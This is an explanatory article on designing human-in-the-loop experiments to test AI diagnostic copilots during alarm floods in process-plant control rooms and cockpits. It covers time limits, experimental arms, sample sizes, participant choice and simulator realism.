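# Human-in-the-loop experiments for testing AI copilots in time-pressured control rooms and cockpits

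## Alarm floods, AI copilots and why people must be in the test

A human-in-the-loop experiment is a controlled test in which people operate a simulated system with and without the aid being studied. It can be used to judge an AI copilot, software that detects, diagnoses or recommends while a human operator makes the decisions. Companies now sell copilots for the control rooms of refineries, chemical plants and power stations, and researchers study similar aids for cockpits. In both settings, the hardest test comes in the minutes after something goes wrong, when alarms arrive faster than anyone can deal with them. Whether a copilot helps in those minutes depends on what the operator does with its advice, so the operator has to be part of the test.

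### How one fault becomes a flood

An industrial control system compares a measured variable, such as the pressure in a vessel, with a limit that engineers chose in advance, and raises an alarm when the variable crosses it. *OperAItor* (2026), which describes language-model agents running a simulated chemical plant, gives a typical rule in which a high alarm comes on when the variable reaches the threshold and clears only once the variable has dropped a set margin below it. The margin prevents a value hovering near the threshold from triggering the alarm repeatedly. The rule does not take into account why the variable crossed the threshold, and acknowledging the alarm does not change anything in the process.

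One fault can set off several alarms because the parts of a plant are connected. In a doctoral thesis at Polytechnique Montréal, *Effects of Automated Diagnostic Tools on Human Performance during Failure Management*, Ung (2025) gives the example of a valve clogged by crystals or chemical residue. Pressure builds up upstream and triggers a high-pressure alarm. Downstream, pressure and flow fall, triggering two more alarms, and a low-temperature alarm may follow if the restriction affects heat transfer. All these alarms are correct, but they may not identify the valve as the cause. Ung calls a flood "easy" when the alarms point clearly to the root cause and "difficult" when they do not. A copilot can help most in a difficult flood, but that is also when the operator has the least information to check its answer against.

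An alarm flood is usually defined as a period with more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes per operator. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), from the Institution of Chemical Engineers' Safety Centre, draws on the standard ISA-18.2 and the industry guide EEMUA 191, and adds that the flood ends when the rate drops below five in 10 minutes. It assumes that an operator needs about 10 minutes, on average, to evaluate one alarm, act on it and see the variable turn back toward normal. At the flood threshold, alarms therefore arrive about ten times faster than an operator can properly handle them. The trade magazine *Chemical Engineering* says operators might keep up with that rate for a short while if the alarms are simple, such as one for a stopped pump that only requires starting the spare. It also reports that much more severe floods, with hundreds of alarms per 10 minutes for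 hours, are common.

The explosion at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 is at the far end of that range. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, by Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes the sequence. An electrical storm disturbed several units that morning, and lightning started a fire that forced the crude distillation unit to shut. The catalytic cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products, kept running. A control valve there was shut while the control system showed it as open, and pumps kept pushing liquid hydrocarbon into a vessel with no open outlet. When the vessel filled, the liquid escaped through the pressure relief system into the flare line, which could not handle it. A pipe failed and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbon. The resulting cloud ignited at a source roughly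 110 metres away, some five hours after the first disturbances.

Ung puts the number of alarms in the final minutes in the hundreds; the figure usually quoted is about 275 in the last ten minutes or so, or one every two seconds. HSE lists the excess of alarms as one of several failures, because it made the operators' response less effective. The others include control panel graphics that gave no proper overview of the process, poor maintenance, a plant modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. A copilot connected to the same instruments would have received the same false valve position. Comparing the flow into the vessel with the flow out might have exposed the error, but the copilot would have had to make that comparison and the operators would have had to believe the copilot over their own display.

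### Four steps against a clock

An operator facing a fault has to detect that something is wrong, diagnose the cause, choose an action and check the result. In an alarm flood, the noise makes it obvious that something is wrong, but the operator can still miss the one alarm that matters. Diagnosis means finding which component has failed, then judging how it failed and how badly.

Choosing an action is hard even in a plant with good procedures. Each alarm that calls for action typically has its own procedure, so an operator who works through a dozen of them may treat a dozen symptoms without addressing the cause. *OperAItor* makes the same point about software agents, which have to respond to the underlying condition of the process rather than treat each alarm as a separate objective.

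The last step is to check the result. If the pressure does not come down, either the diagnosis or the remedy was wrong, and the operator starts again with less time. The trade publication BIC Magazine gives an example from Angela Summers, president of the safety consultancy SIS-TECH Solutions. An inlet valve has failed open, the procedure calls for closing it, and the valve does not respond. The operator must decide whether to send someone to look at it, isolate the line upstream or do something else before time runs out. In the plant that *OperAItor* simulates, a worsening condition first raises an alarm, then trips an interlock (an automatic protective action), and finally stops the plant.

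Summers complains that many facilities count the operator's response as a layer of protection without ever testing it under realistic conditions. Until they do, she says, it is "still an assumption". She has a stake in the matter, as does Honeywell, which supplies the simulator the article describes. But the logic is sound, and it also applies to an operator with a copilot, who is a new and equally untested layer.

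Pilots can face the same task. On 4 November 2010, an engine of a Qantas Airbus A380 burst as the aircraft climbed through 7,000 feet out of Singapore. *QantasA380 Accident Report*, from the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), describes how debris from that single failure damaged the structure and left the crew with many system failures. According to Australian Aviation's *ATSB highlight’s QF32 crew’s “professional” response*, the aircraft's fault display showed messages about the fuel system, the centre of gravity, and the loss of automatic thrust and automatic landing, among other things. The crew considered returning immediately but decided to hold. They spent 50 minutes working through the messages and procedures, then tested how the aircraft handled before making the approach.

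They had advantages that another crew might lack: five pilots in the cockpit, a working autopilot and an aircraft that could circle for most of an hour. The crews in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 had only minutes. A plant operator who cannot find the fault can often shut the unit down, at a cost. Pilots have no equivalent, so a wrong diagnosis early in a flight emergency can use up time they cannot recover.

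### What copilots do now

Current products and prototypes intervene at different points in this sequence. Some try to warn operators before the first alarm. Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant, which went on sale in March 2026, uses language models to combine a site's history with live data and warns operators of coming problems. ControlRooms, a company in Austin, promises something similar from its troubleshooting agents, which use models of how thousands of process variables normally move together (Chemical Online, *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*).

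Other tools help manage the flood itself. Automation World's *Emerson Expands Ovation AI Portfolio with New Intelligent Agents* describes five agents for power and water plants, which Emerson planned to launch in autumn 2026. One ranks and summarises alarms during a flood, and another looks for the root cause. Ranking or filtering alarms so that the important ones stand out is called alarm prioritisation, and plants can do it without AI diagnosis. If an operator does better with a copilot in a test, the cause may therefore be the shorter alarm list rather than the diagnosis.

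*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes a research copilot in a simulated formaldehyde plant. The copilot gave the root cause of a predicted failure before the alarm sounded, shortened the procedure, and supplied the exact value to enter into the controller. The operator still entered the value by hand, so the decision formally stayed with the human. But an operator who wanted to question that value would have had to reconstruct the diagnosis, the procedure and the calculation behind it.

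The next step is software that acts without the operator typing anything. In June 2026 Honeywell (2026) introduced Experion Cognition, which includes the Operations Assistant and also makes automated decisions on the operator's behalf. In October, Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise announced agents that would "recommend or initiate" corrective actions, according to Chemical Processing's *Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE Develop Industrial AI Agents*. Software that acts by itself is no longer a copilot, and the person in the room becomes its supervisor.

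How much do the makers know about the effect on operators? When it launched the Operations Assistant, Honeywell (2026) reported that in pilots with partners including Chevron and TotalEnergies, predictions came on average 5 to 10 minutes before the alarm would have occurred. Honeywell (2025) had earlier described one pilot, on the delayed coking unit of TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, in which the software forecast five potential events, on average 12 minutes ahead.

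Five events on one unit is a small sample, and lead time measures only the software's performance. In neither statement does Honeywell report how many warnings were false, how many events the tool missed, or how operators performed with and without it. Its claim that the warnings let operators act quickly may well be true. A warning of 5 to 10 minutes would be substantial compared with the ten minutes that the IChemE Safety Centre allows for handling one alarm. But operators could waste that time on a false prediction, or fail to act on a correct one because they don't believe it.

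### Why accuracy on recorded data does not settle the matter

Developers usually test diagnostic software on recorded or simulated alarm data, and the scores are high. Of the methods Ung reviews, one classified floods from an offshore oil and gas plant with an average accuracy of 92.2%, another reached 98% on a simulated nuclear power plant, and a third was perfect on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard benchmark that simulates a chemical plant. Software can evidently diagnose faults very well when they resemble the ones in the data.

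Some of these figures would be lower if they accounted for what the operator would have seen. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026) is unusually open about this. Its headline measure counts an episode as correct if any of the model's successive diagnoses matches a true cause. The accuracy of the final diagnosis alone is consistently lower, and the model commonly reports other diagnoses before it reaches the right one. The headline measure does not penalise these early errors, although an operator in a control room might have acted on the first of them.

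Even a perfectly fair accuracy score doesn't show whether a copilot helps operators. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that operators working alone diagnose 90 of 100 faults correctly, and that two copilots tested on the same recorded data also get 90 right. With either copilot, operators reach the correct diagnosis in 87 of the 90 cases where the advice is right. They check the first copilot's advice with some care and correct 6 of its 10 errors, for a total of 93 correct diagnoses. They accept the second copilot's advice almost without looking and correct only 1 of its 10 errors, for a total of 88. The copilots are equally accurate, but operators do better with the first than they do alone, and worse with the second. The difference depends on how operators respond to the advice, which recordings of past alarms can't show.

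Those numbers depend on what human-factors researchers call *situation awareness* and *workload*. Situation awareness is the operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Workload is the mental demand the task places on the operator, which researchers rate by questionnaire or infer from behaviour and physiology. A copilot that searches the alarm list for the operator can lower workload, but it can also lower situation awareness, because the operator learned the state of the plant by doing that search.

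*Over-reliance* means following the AI's advice when it is wrong. An operator is *out of the loop* when the software has done so much of the work that the operator no longer follows the process closely enough to step in. Each can make the other worse, since an operator who has lost track of the plant has little basis for disputing a confidently worded diagnosis.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this is what normally happens. They build on what Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation: the more the automated system can do, the more the operator's skill and awareness fade, so the operator is least prepared when most needed. They argue that putting a person in the loop does not by itself produce oversight. Theirs is a position paper, though, and much of its recent evidence comes from people using chatbots and coding assistants,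 not from licensed pilots or trained board operators responding to an alarm. Training and procedures might protect pilots and operators, or time pressure might make them rely on the software more. Ung's study in a simulated chemical plant gives some reason to worry about the second possibility, because participants kept following wrong diagnoses even while they reported trusting the tool less.

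## Deciding what to compare, and with how many operators

An experiment can reveal over-reliance or a real benefit only if it tests a claim that could turn out to be false. A suitable claim is that operators with the AI reach the right diagnosis or action within the time the hazard allows more often than comparable operators without it. Under this claim, a correct diagnosis that comes too late counts as a failure. People can like a tool that makes them perform worse, so it is not enough to show that operators like the AI, as a supplier might prefer to do.

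### How long the hazard allows

The time limit should come from the plant or the aircraft, because a limit that the experimenter picks for convenience can make any copilot look good or useless. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, describe how engineers at the contractor Amec Foster Wheeler work it out for a process plant. They take the variable most closely tied to the hazard and calculate:

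time to hazard = (value at which the hazard occurs − value at which the alarm sounds) ÷ rate of change

One of their examples is a distillation column that normally runs at 0.6 bar above atmospheric pressure. The alarm sounds at 0.9 bar and the design limit is 5.3 bar, so the pressure must rise 4.4 bar after the alarm to reach the limit. At an invented rate of 0.4 bar a minute, that would take 11 minutes. Real pressures do not rise at a constant rate, so the engineers then close the valve in a dynamic simulation of the unit and read off the time.

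The operator has only part of the 11 minutes to reach a decision. EEMUA's *Operator Response Time* defines response time as running from the alarm to the moment when action is required, which comes before the hazard. Suppose, for illustration, that the operator needs one minute to carry out the remedy and the pressure takes two more to respond. That leaves eight minutes to notice the problem, diagnose it and choose a remedy. The experimenter would start the clock at the alarm and count a correct decision in the ninth minute as a failure.

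Sometimes the calculation shows that a plant should not rely on an operator at all. For the three hazards that Akintoye and Harrow simulated, the times fell well below the 20 to 30 minute minimum that the EEMUA 191 guide recommends for a safety alarm, and they concluded that these alarms could not count as a layer of protection. Such a plant needs an automatic trip. A copilot might still help operators avoid an unnecessary shutdown, but they would have only until the trip to act. In *Analysing "Human-in-the-Loop" for Advances in Process Safety*, Amazu, Briwa and colleagues (2023) set such a limit for a simulated formaldehyde plant, giving participants seven minutes from the first alarm to keep a pressure switch from activating.

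The same arithmetic works in flight, with height or fuel in place of pressure. In an invented example, an aircraft without engine power is at 6,000 feet, is losing 1,500 feet a minute, and must be lined up with a landing site by 1,500 feet. The crew has three minutes, minus the time the turn takes.

Before using a time limit, the experimenter should check that someone can meet it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asks for something similar when plants rely on manual actions after a fire. Its criteria include timed demonstrations in which staff carry out the actions as far as possible. In a copilot trial, an experienced operator who already knows the fault can run the scenario. If that operator runs out of time, no arm of the experiment can succeed, so the scenario will not distinguish between the arms.

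### The arms and what each one isolates

An arm is one of the conditions that an experiment compares. Comparing only two arms, the old interface and the new interface with its AI, is a poor design because it can't separate the AI's effect from the effects of other changes to the interface. Suppose, with invented numbers, that operators reach the right diagnosis in time in 70% of trials on the old interface and 85% on the new one, which also ranks the alarms and puts the procedures on screen. If operators with those improvements and no AI would have reached 83%, the AI accounts for 2 of the 15 percentage points, and the plant could have had the other 13 without buying it. The two-arm result would be the same if the AI had produced the whole improvement.

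A fuller set of arms separates the possibilities:

| Arm | What the operator has | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Current interface | Today's alarms, displays and procedures | How well operators do now |
| Better alarms, no AI | Prioritised alarms and every other improvement that comes with the copilot | How much the plant could gain without AI |
| AI with right advice | The better alarms and a correct diagnosis | The benefit of the diagnosis itself |
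| AI with wrong advice | The better alarms and an incorrect diagnosis | The harm from over-reliance |
| AI with no answer | The better alarms and a copilot that reports no diagnosis | Whether operators lose time waiting for it |
| AI alone | No operator | Whether the operator adds anything |

Judging the AI therefore requires comparing it with the arm that has better alarms but no AI. Comparing it with the current interface measures the benefit of the whole upgrade to the plant.

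Even a careful comparison may measure the combined effect of several features. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, both groups had the same on-screen procedures and only one had the AI's suggestion box, so a difference between them would be due to the box. But the box offered several kinds of help at once, and the comparison cannot show which of them mattered. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) compared four groups in a formaldehyde-plant simulator, adding better alarms, then on-screen procedures, then AI. This design measures the effect of each addition, but only with the earlier additions already in place. To find out whether the AI helps most where the alarms are bad, the experimenter needs another group that uses the AI with the original alarms.

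It is usually better to give each operator a mix of trials with right, wrong and no advice than to assign each type to a separate group. An operator whose copilot is wrong every time will soon ignore it. The experimenter can instead give wrong advice on a few trials and correct advice on the rest, and compare each trial with unaided performance on the same scenario. Otherwise, if wrong advice came only in the hardest scenarios, their difficulty would look like harm from the AI.

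The share of trials with wrong advice affects the result. In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Raji and Liu (2025) model a decision-maker who follows an algorithm less as its visible errors accumulate. If operators behave this way, a test in which half the advice is wrong measures their response to a copilot that is probably much worse than the one the plant intends to install. But at a realistic error rate, such as one in 20, each operator may see only one wrong diagnosis in a day of testing. The practical answer is to give each operator one or two trials with wrong advice, late enough for some trust to have formed, and to recruit more operators.

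When a copilot gives no answer in an unfamiliar alarm flood, the operator may still lose a minute watching the panel. The no-answer arm tests for this effect, but it is easy to forget because nothing dramatic happens in it. If operators do worse with a silent copilot than with no copilot, any later decision about deployment should count that harm.

Testing the AI alone needs no participants, since the experimenter only runs the software on the same scenarios. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, cite earlier work by Ben-Michael and colleagues that compared people alone, people with an algorithm and the algorithm alone on pretrial release decisions. An operator with a copilot may do better than an unaided operator but worse than the software alone, which would mean that operators were rejecting good advice. Wang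 and Baiocchi also describe an easy precaution, which is to run the algorithm silently during the unassisted trials and record what it would have recommended, so that the experimenter knows which unaided errors the advice could have prevented.

### One arm per person, or several

The experimenter can assign each person to one arm (a between-person design) or put each person through several (a within-person design). People differ a great deal in skill, and a within-person design removes those differences by comparing each person with themselves. To detect a gap of half a standard deviation with the usual 80% chance, a between-person trial needs about 64 people in each of two arms, or 128 in all. A within-person trial needs about 34 people in total if people's scores in the two arms correlate at 0.5.

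This saving has a drawback, because what people learn in the first trial affects how they perform in the second. Someone who has traced a flood to a blocked valve will recognise the fault next time, so each arm needs a different fault of similar difficulty, and the experimenter has to rotate the faults across the arms. People also get faster with practice. Counterbalancing corrects for this by having half the participants take the arms in the opposite order. If practice saves everyone a minute in the second session, the average time then falls equally in both arms.

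Counterbalancing does not remove carry-over that depends on which arm came first. Suppose operators who start with the copilot stop searching the alarm list for themselves and are then two minutes slower when they work unaided, while those who start unaided show no such effect. Averaged over both orders, the unaided arm looks one minute slower than it should, which overstates the copilot's benefit by a minute. These numbers are invented, but the direction is plausible for any aid that replaces part of the operator's own thinking.

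Even when the experimenter randomises every trial, the usual analysis assumes that showing advice on one case does not affect the decision on another. Raji and Liu give a reason to doubt this. In an experiment they discuss, a Wisconsin judge saw a risk score for even-numbered cases but not for odd-numbered ones. They argue that a judge who sees the score only half the time might ignore it in every case to be consistent, though the same judge would use it if it were always shown. Their evidence is mathematical models and a simulation built on that experiment's data. An earlier test on the case data found no sign of such spillover, but Wang and Baiocchi note that the test may have been too weak to detect it.

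The safer design for a copilot trial gives AI support to some people and not others, and varies the scenario and the correctness of the advice within each person. Amazu, Briwa and colleagues planned a trial with this structure, in which the type of support differed between groups and everyone took the same three scenarios in order of rising complexity. The groups remain comparable, but because the flood scenario always came last, comparing it with the easier ones would mix its effect with those of practice and fatigue. A random or rotated order would easily have avoided this.

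Three operators who talk to one another during a flood produce one diagnosis, and if one of them distrusts the copilot, the others will hear about it. Eight crews of three therefore provide eight observations, not 24, and the experimenter should assign whole crews to arms. Testing individuals is cheaper but removes the colleague who might have caught the error. The NRC's test programme offers a compromise. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF)* (Hughes, D'Agostino and colleagues, 2023) describes placing a formerly licensed operator from the research team in the supervisor's role, so that participants had as similar an experience as possible. This gives each participant a colleague who behaves consistently, but it doesn't show how real crews argue.

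### First use and long use

Suppose operators do better on the first day with a copilot. The result may not hold after a year, and it may also be worse than what they will achieve once they know the tool. Wang and Baiocchi treat these as separate quantities. They define four effects, each a difference between people with different histories who face a decision at the same moment. Invented success rates in a tenth session make the definitions concrete:

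| History before the tenth session | AI in the tenth session? | Right diagnosis in time |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | No | 70% |
| No AI | Yes | 80% |
| AI throughout | Yes | 74% |
| AI throughout | No | 62% |

The *immediate effect* is the gain for someone who gets the AI for the first time, here 80 minus 70, or 10 points. The *habituation effect* compares long-term users with first-time users, here 74 minus 80, a loss of 6 points. Their sum is the *global effect*, the 4-point difference between having the AI all along and never having it. The *skilling effect* compares long-term users whose AI has been taken away with people who never had it, here 62 minus 70, a loss of 8 points. In this example, a one-day trial would show a 10-point benefit, but a plant that bought the copilot because of that result would gain only 4 points in the long run, and its operators would be less able to cope when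 the copilot failed.

An immediate loss followed by a gain suggests a need for training before first use. An immediate gain that fades could mean growing over-reliance on the advice or growing indifference to it, and Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to tell these apart. In their review, only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with repeated exposure.

Each quantity needs its own design. For the immediate effect, one session with newly trained people is enough. For the global effect, the experimenter assigns people to AI or no AI for many sessions and compares the two groups at the end. Randomising the AI afresh on each trial looks efficient but gives a biased answer if habits form. Where people agree with the algorithm more often the more they use it, the bias in a long experiment approaches

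−(1 − p) × (2a − 1) × b

where p is the share of trials with AI, a is the AI's accuracy and b is the rise in agreement between no exposure and full exposure. With half the trials assisted, 90% accuracy and a 20-point rise (invented inputs), the experiment understates the global effect by 8 points.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a *stepped double wedge* to estimate all four effects. Some people always have the AI, some never do, some start using it at staggered times and some lose it at staggered times. Their illustration uses 20 people over five periods, but precise estimates need far more people. In their simulations of growing automation bias, the design estimated the global effect more accurately than per-trial randomisation only above roughly 175 people when habit formation was strong, and above about 3,700 when it was weak. They suggest that trials with few decision-makers may do better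 with two parallel groups.

A control-room team could run a smaller version with the same definitions. Two groups would work for several weeks, one with the copilot and one without, and half of each group would then switch for a final alarm flood. That produces the four rows of the table at a single point in time. The weeks before the flood should include ordinary shifts, because operators will form habits mostly on minor alarms and rarely meet a serious flood.

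The formal results assume a fixed algorithm that makes one discrete recommendation. Many current copilots are built on language models, which Wang and Baiocchi say mostly fall outside that scope. The difference between first use and long use still matters for these copilots, perhaps more so, but if the model were updated in the middle of a long trial, the experimenter couldn't tell whether a change in results came from the operators or the software.

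### Students or licensed operators

A university can recruit a hundred engineering students in a term. Licensed operators are scarce and expensive, and each day they spend in the simulator is a day off shift. Using students therefore allows larger samples and more freedom to try several designs, but the results are less relevant than those from professionals. How much less relevant depends on what the experiment measures.

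The closest comparison used Rancor, a simplified nuclear simulator. Park, Boring and colleagues (2022), in *Human Unimodel for Nuclear Technology to Enhance Reliability (HUNTER) Demonstration*, ran 20 professional operators and 20 nuclear engineering students through six scenarios each, three of which included a fault. Both groups followed paper procedures after two or three hours of training. Students made 0.009 errors per task and operators made 0.006. Students also rated their workload higher (4.2 versus 3.1 on a standard scale) and their situation awareness lower. Time per task barely differed between the groups.

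The relationship between workload and errors matters more for copilot trials. Students who reported higher workload made more errors, with a correlation of 0.49. Among operators, the correlation was 0.17 and not statistically significant. An experimenter who tested only students might conclude that a copilot that lowers workload will also prevent errors, but these data don't establish that for operators.

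Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2022), in *Novices as Models of Expert Operators*, defend student samples on a principle they call "equal but different", in which the experimenter simplifies the controls and procedures until students feel the same kind and amount of workload that experts feel on the real task. They compared 71 students with 18 expert operators on the same simulator and found no significant difference in overall workload or in any of the six components of the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire. This is limited support, because groups of that size give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about three quarters of a standard deviation or more. The experts' ratings were generally lower, which is the direction Park and colleagues found, and on a second questionnaire the experts reported significantly less of three kinds of demand. Most importantly, equal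 workload is little evidence that two people would reach the same diagnosis.

The NRC's own programme chose roughly the right tasks for students. Hughes and colleagues used them only for tasks that rest on rules and practised skills, such as checking an indicator or operating a control, because students lack the knowledge for the rest. Student results on these simpler tasks can transfer well. In a later reanalysis, *Human Performance Test Facility Volume 5*, Dickerson and Hughes Green (2025) found that students and former operators both made repeated attempts at the same touchscreen action, especially on controls near the top and bottom of the screen. Testing students alone would have been enough to find that flaw in the interface. Both groups also rated their workload lower than the physiological measurements suggested.

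Students lack the knowledge needed to diagnose a difficult alarm flood, in which the alarms do not point to the cause. An experiment with students who do worse in every arm could still estimate the difference between arms correctly, but only if expertise does not change how people respond to the AI, and there are reasons to think it does. Students may gain more from a correct AI diagnosis because they were less likely to find it alone, and they may be less able to recognise an incorrect one. Experienced operators might also dismiss correct advice that conflicts with a theory they favour. A student sample could therefore overestimate or underestimate the AI's benefit to operators, and a larger one would make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

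Idaho National Laboratory, which developed Rancor with the University of Idaho, presents students and simplified simulators as complementing, not replacing, studies in full-scope simulators, which reproduce a whole plant and its real controls. For a copilot, that suggests using students to remove interface faults, compare ways of presenting advice and estimate how much results vary. Trials in which the copilot gives wrong advice should use working operators if the results will support a decision to install it. If only a few operators are available, those trials should have priority.

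### How many people

A sample-size calculation starts from the smallest difference that would change the decision. By convention, experimenters accept a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance, or *power*, of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. For an average, such as diagnosis time, the number of people in each of two arms is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

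where d is the difference in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. With d at 0.85 the formula gives 22, and a correction for small samples makes it 23. That is the size of each group in the experiment of Amazu and colleagues, so a study of that size is likely to detect only differences of about 0.85 standard deviations or more. If diagnosis times had a standard deviation of three minutes (an invented figure), the copilot would have to save about two and a half minutes before the experimenter could count on seeing it.

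Errors take more people, because each trial yields only a yes or a no. To compare two error rates p₁ and p₂, with p̄ as their average, the standard formula is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

For a fall in the error rate from 30% to 15%, p̄ is 0.225. The numerator is about 2.71 and the denominator is 0.0225, which gives 121 people per arm, or 242 for two arms. Detecting a fall from 30% to 20% would take about 294 per arm. With 23 per arm, an experimenter would have less than one chance in four of detecting even the fall to 15%.

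Few companies can put 242 board operators through a simulator. Giving each person several scenarios reduces the number of people needed, but not in proportion to the number of scenarios, because a careful operator tends to be careful every time. If each person runs m scenarios and two results from the same person correlate at r, the number of trials needed is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1) × r. For illustration, with three scenarios and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.6, so each arm needs about 194 trials instead of 121, but only 65 people. The same formula applies to operators within a crew if each gives a separate answer.

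Analysts who ignore the correlation between runs by the same person overstate their certainty. Park and colleagues mark a correlation of 0.128 between situation awareness and the number of control actions as significant at the 5% level. That is correct only if all 240 scenario runs are independent, which they are not, because each of the 40 participants contributed six. With a sample size of 40, the correlation would have to reach about 0.31 to be significant.

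Small studies are still worth running because they can expose a large harm, even though they can't settle whether a copilot has a modest benefit. If 8 of 12 licensed operators follow a wrong diagnosis, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 35% to 90%, and even a 35% rate should stop an installation. It is harder to show that a copilot is safe. If none of 20 operators follows the wrong diagnosis, the true rate could still be as high as 14%. A small study can also show that operators misread the display, and it can supply the standard deviation for planning a larger trial. It should report a confidence interval with every result, because "no significant difference" with 23 people per arm is compatible with a copilot that helps a lot and with one that does harm. Several plants with the same simulator could also run one protocol and combine their operators into a larger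 sample.

### Many outcomes and a plan written in advance

A simulator records so much that an analyst may be tempted to compare arms on time to first action, time to diagnosis, errors, alarms acknowledged, screens opened, workload, situation awareness and eye movements. If the copilot has no effect on 20 independent measures, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a "significant" difference at the 5% level.

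The simplest protection against false positives from multiple tests, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method controls the same risk but is slightly less severe. The analyst ranks the results from smallest p-value to largest, tests the first at 5% divided by the number of tests, the next at 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Park and colleagues compared students and operators on 11 measures and found five differences below the 5% threshold. Under Holm's method, only the difference in workload remains significant, and the difference in errors (p = 0.046) is among the four that do not.

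Whether that error result should count depends on when the researchers chose errors as an outcome. If they had named errors in advance as the primary outcome, 0.046 would have passed without correction. Preregistration lets readers check this. Before the first participant arrives, the experimenter files a dated plan in a public registry that lists the claim, the time limit, the arms, the primary outcome, the number of participants, the rules for excluding trials and the analysis. The report can still include other measures as exploratory results, and they may explain why the copilot helped or failed.

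A copilot trial may reasonably have two primary comparisons, with right advice and wrong advice each compared against the better-alarms arm. If each comparison is tested at the 2.5% significance level, detecting a change between 15% and 30% requires about 147 people per arm instead of 121. Experimenters who cannot recruit that many should decide beforehand which comparison has priority. There is a stronger case for prioritizing wrong advice if the copilot will advise people during emergencies, because developers can estimate how often the software is right from recorded data but need to test it with operators to learn what happens when it is wrong.

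## Choosing a simulator

The simulator limits what an experiment can show. For example, a simulator with only 16 alarms cannot produce a serious alarm flood, and one without an electrical system cannot simulate an electrical fault. The choice also affects who takes part, because an experimenter can bring a laptop simulator to a refinery, while operators have to travel to a full-scope control room simulator. Most copilot projects will need a simple simulator while the design is still changing, and a realistic one before anyone decides to install the copilot.

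### Realism in the physics, the interface and the task

*A Graded Approach to Simulators* (Gideon and Boring, 2023) describes a simulator's realism in terms of breadth, which is how many of the plant's systems it includes, and depth, which is how closely those systems behave like the real ones. A *part-task simulator* models one system in detail, such as the turbine controls. A *basic principles simulator* covers the main systems of a whole plant in little detail. A *replica*, or full-scope simulator, has both breadth and depth and reproduces the control room of one particular plant. The paper adds generic simulators, which behave realistically but represent a class of plants, and "eclectic" ones, which closely follow a real control room but include features it lacks. By that definition, adding a copilot to a full-scope simulator makes it eclectic.

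A *microworld* simulates only the essential workings of a real system, so a newcomer can learn to run it in about an hour. The nuclear microworld Rancor counts as a basic principles simulator in Gideon and Boring's scheme.

Their scheme uses "physical fidelity" for both a simulator's breadth and its resemblance to the real equipment. This is a problem for copilot trials because a simulator can cover a whole reactor while looking nothing like its control room. Someone planning a trial should assess the realism of the physics, the interface and the task separately, because a weakness in each distorts the results differently.

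The simulator's physics matter because operators can test the copilot's advice by acting on the plant. Suppose the copilot diagnoses a stuck valve. An operator who doubts this can move the valve and watch the flow downstream. If the simulator omits that flow or models it unrealistically, the operator loses a way to catch a wrong diagnosis, and the experiment will overstate over-reliance. The physics also determine how long the operator has to act before the hazard occurs.

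An unfamiliar simulator interface can make a copilot seem more useful than it is. Working operators take longer to find information on displays they don't know, so a panel that just names the fault saves them more time than it would at their own workstation.

Task realism covers the operator's other duties, such as answering the phone, directing staff in the field and keeping other units running. Someone whose only job is to judge a diagnosis will probably check it more carefully than someone with four other jobs, so an experiment without those duties may underestimate over-reliance. Simulated time also has to keep running while the operator works. Gideon and Boring distinguish a simulator from a simulation by its continuous interaction with a person, which some otherwise attractive software doesn't support.

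More realism usually means fewer participants. In a hypothetical study, the same budget might cover 12 operators in a full-scope facility or 60 operators using a laptop simulator at several plants. With 6 people in each of two arms, the smallest difference in averages the study could reliably detect is about 1.6 standard deviations at best, according to the sample-size formula. With 30 in each arm, it is about 0.7. A team comparing several ways of presenting advice would do better with the laptops.

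### What a simple simulator can answer

Rancor shows how much a microworld can do. In *Studying Control Room Operations on a Shoestring Budget*, Ulrich (2022) explains that Rancor's developers at Idaho National Laboratory first adapted another microworld, but replaced it with a fixed design that was easier to maintain. In the first experiments, students had an hour of training and a guided practice session, then brought a simulated reactor from shutdown to supplying the grid while dealing with unexpected reactor or turbine trips.

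Those early scenarios would not have suited a diagnosis experiment, because every component still worked after the trip. The developers later added component faults and emergency procedures. An experimenter testing a copilot that diagnoses faults should check that any microworld under consideration can simulate them.

Microworlds are good at finding problems with displays. In one project, licensed operators reviewed a prototype display for diverting steam from a reactor to a nearby chemical process, such as hydrogen production. Students then ran the same scenarios in Rancor and reported similar kinds of usability problems. The designers revised the display before testing it again with licensed operators, in 15 trials on a full-scope simulator. They could then use the expensive simulator sessions mainly to study how the plant and the operators behaved. Ulrich says the student results have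 no basis unless experts check the design before anyone simplifies it for students.

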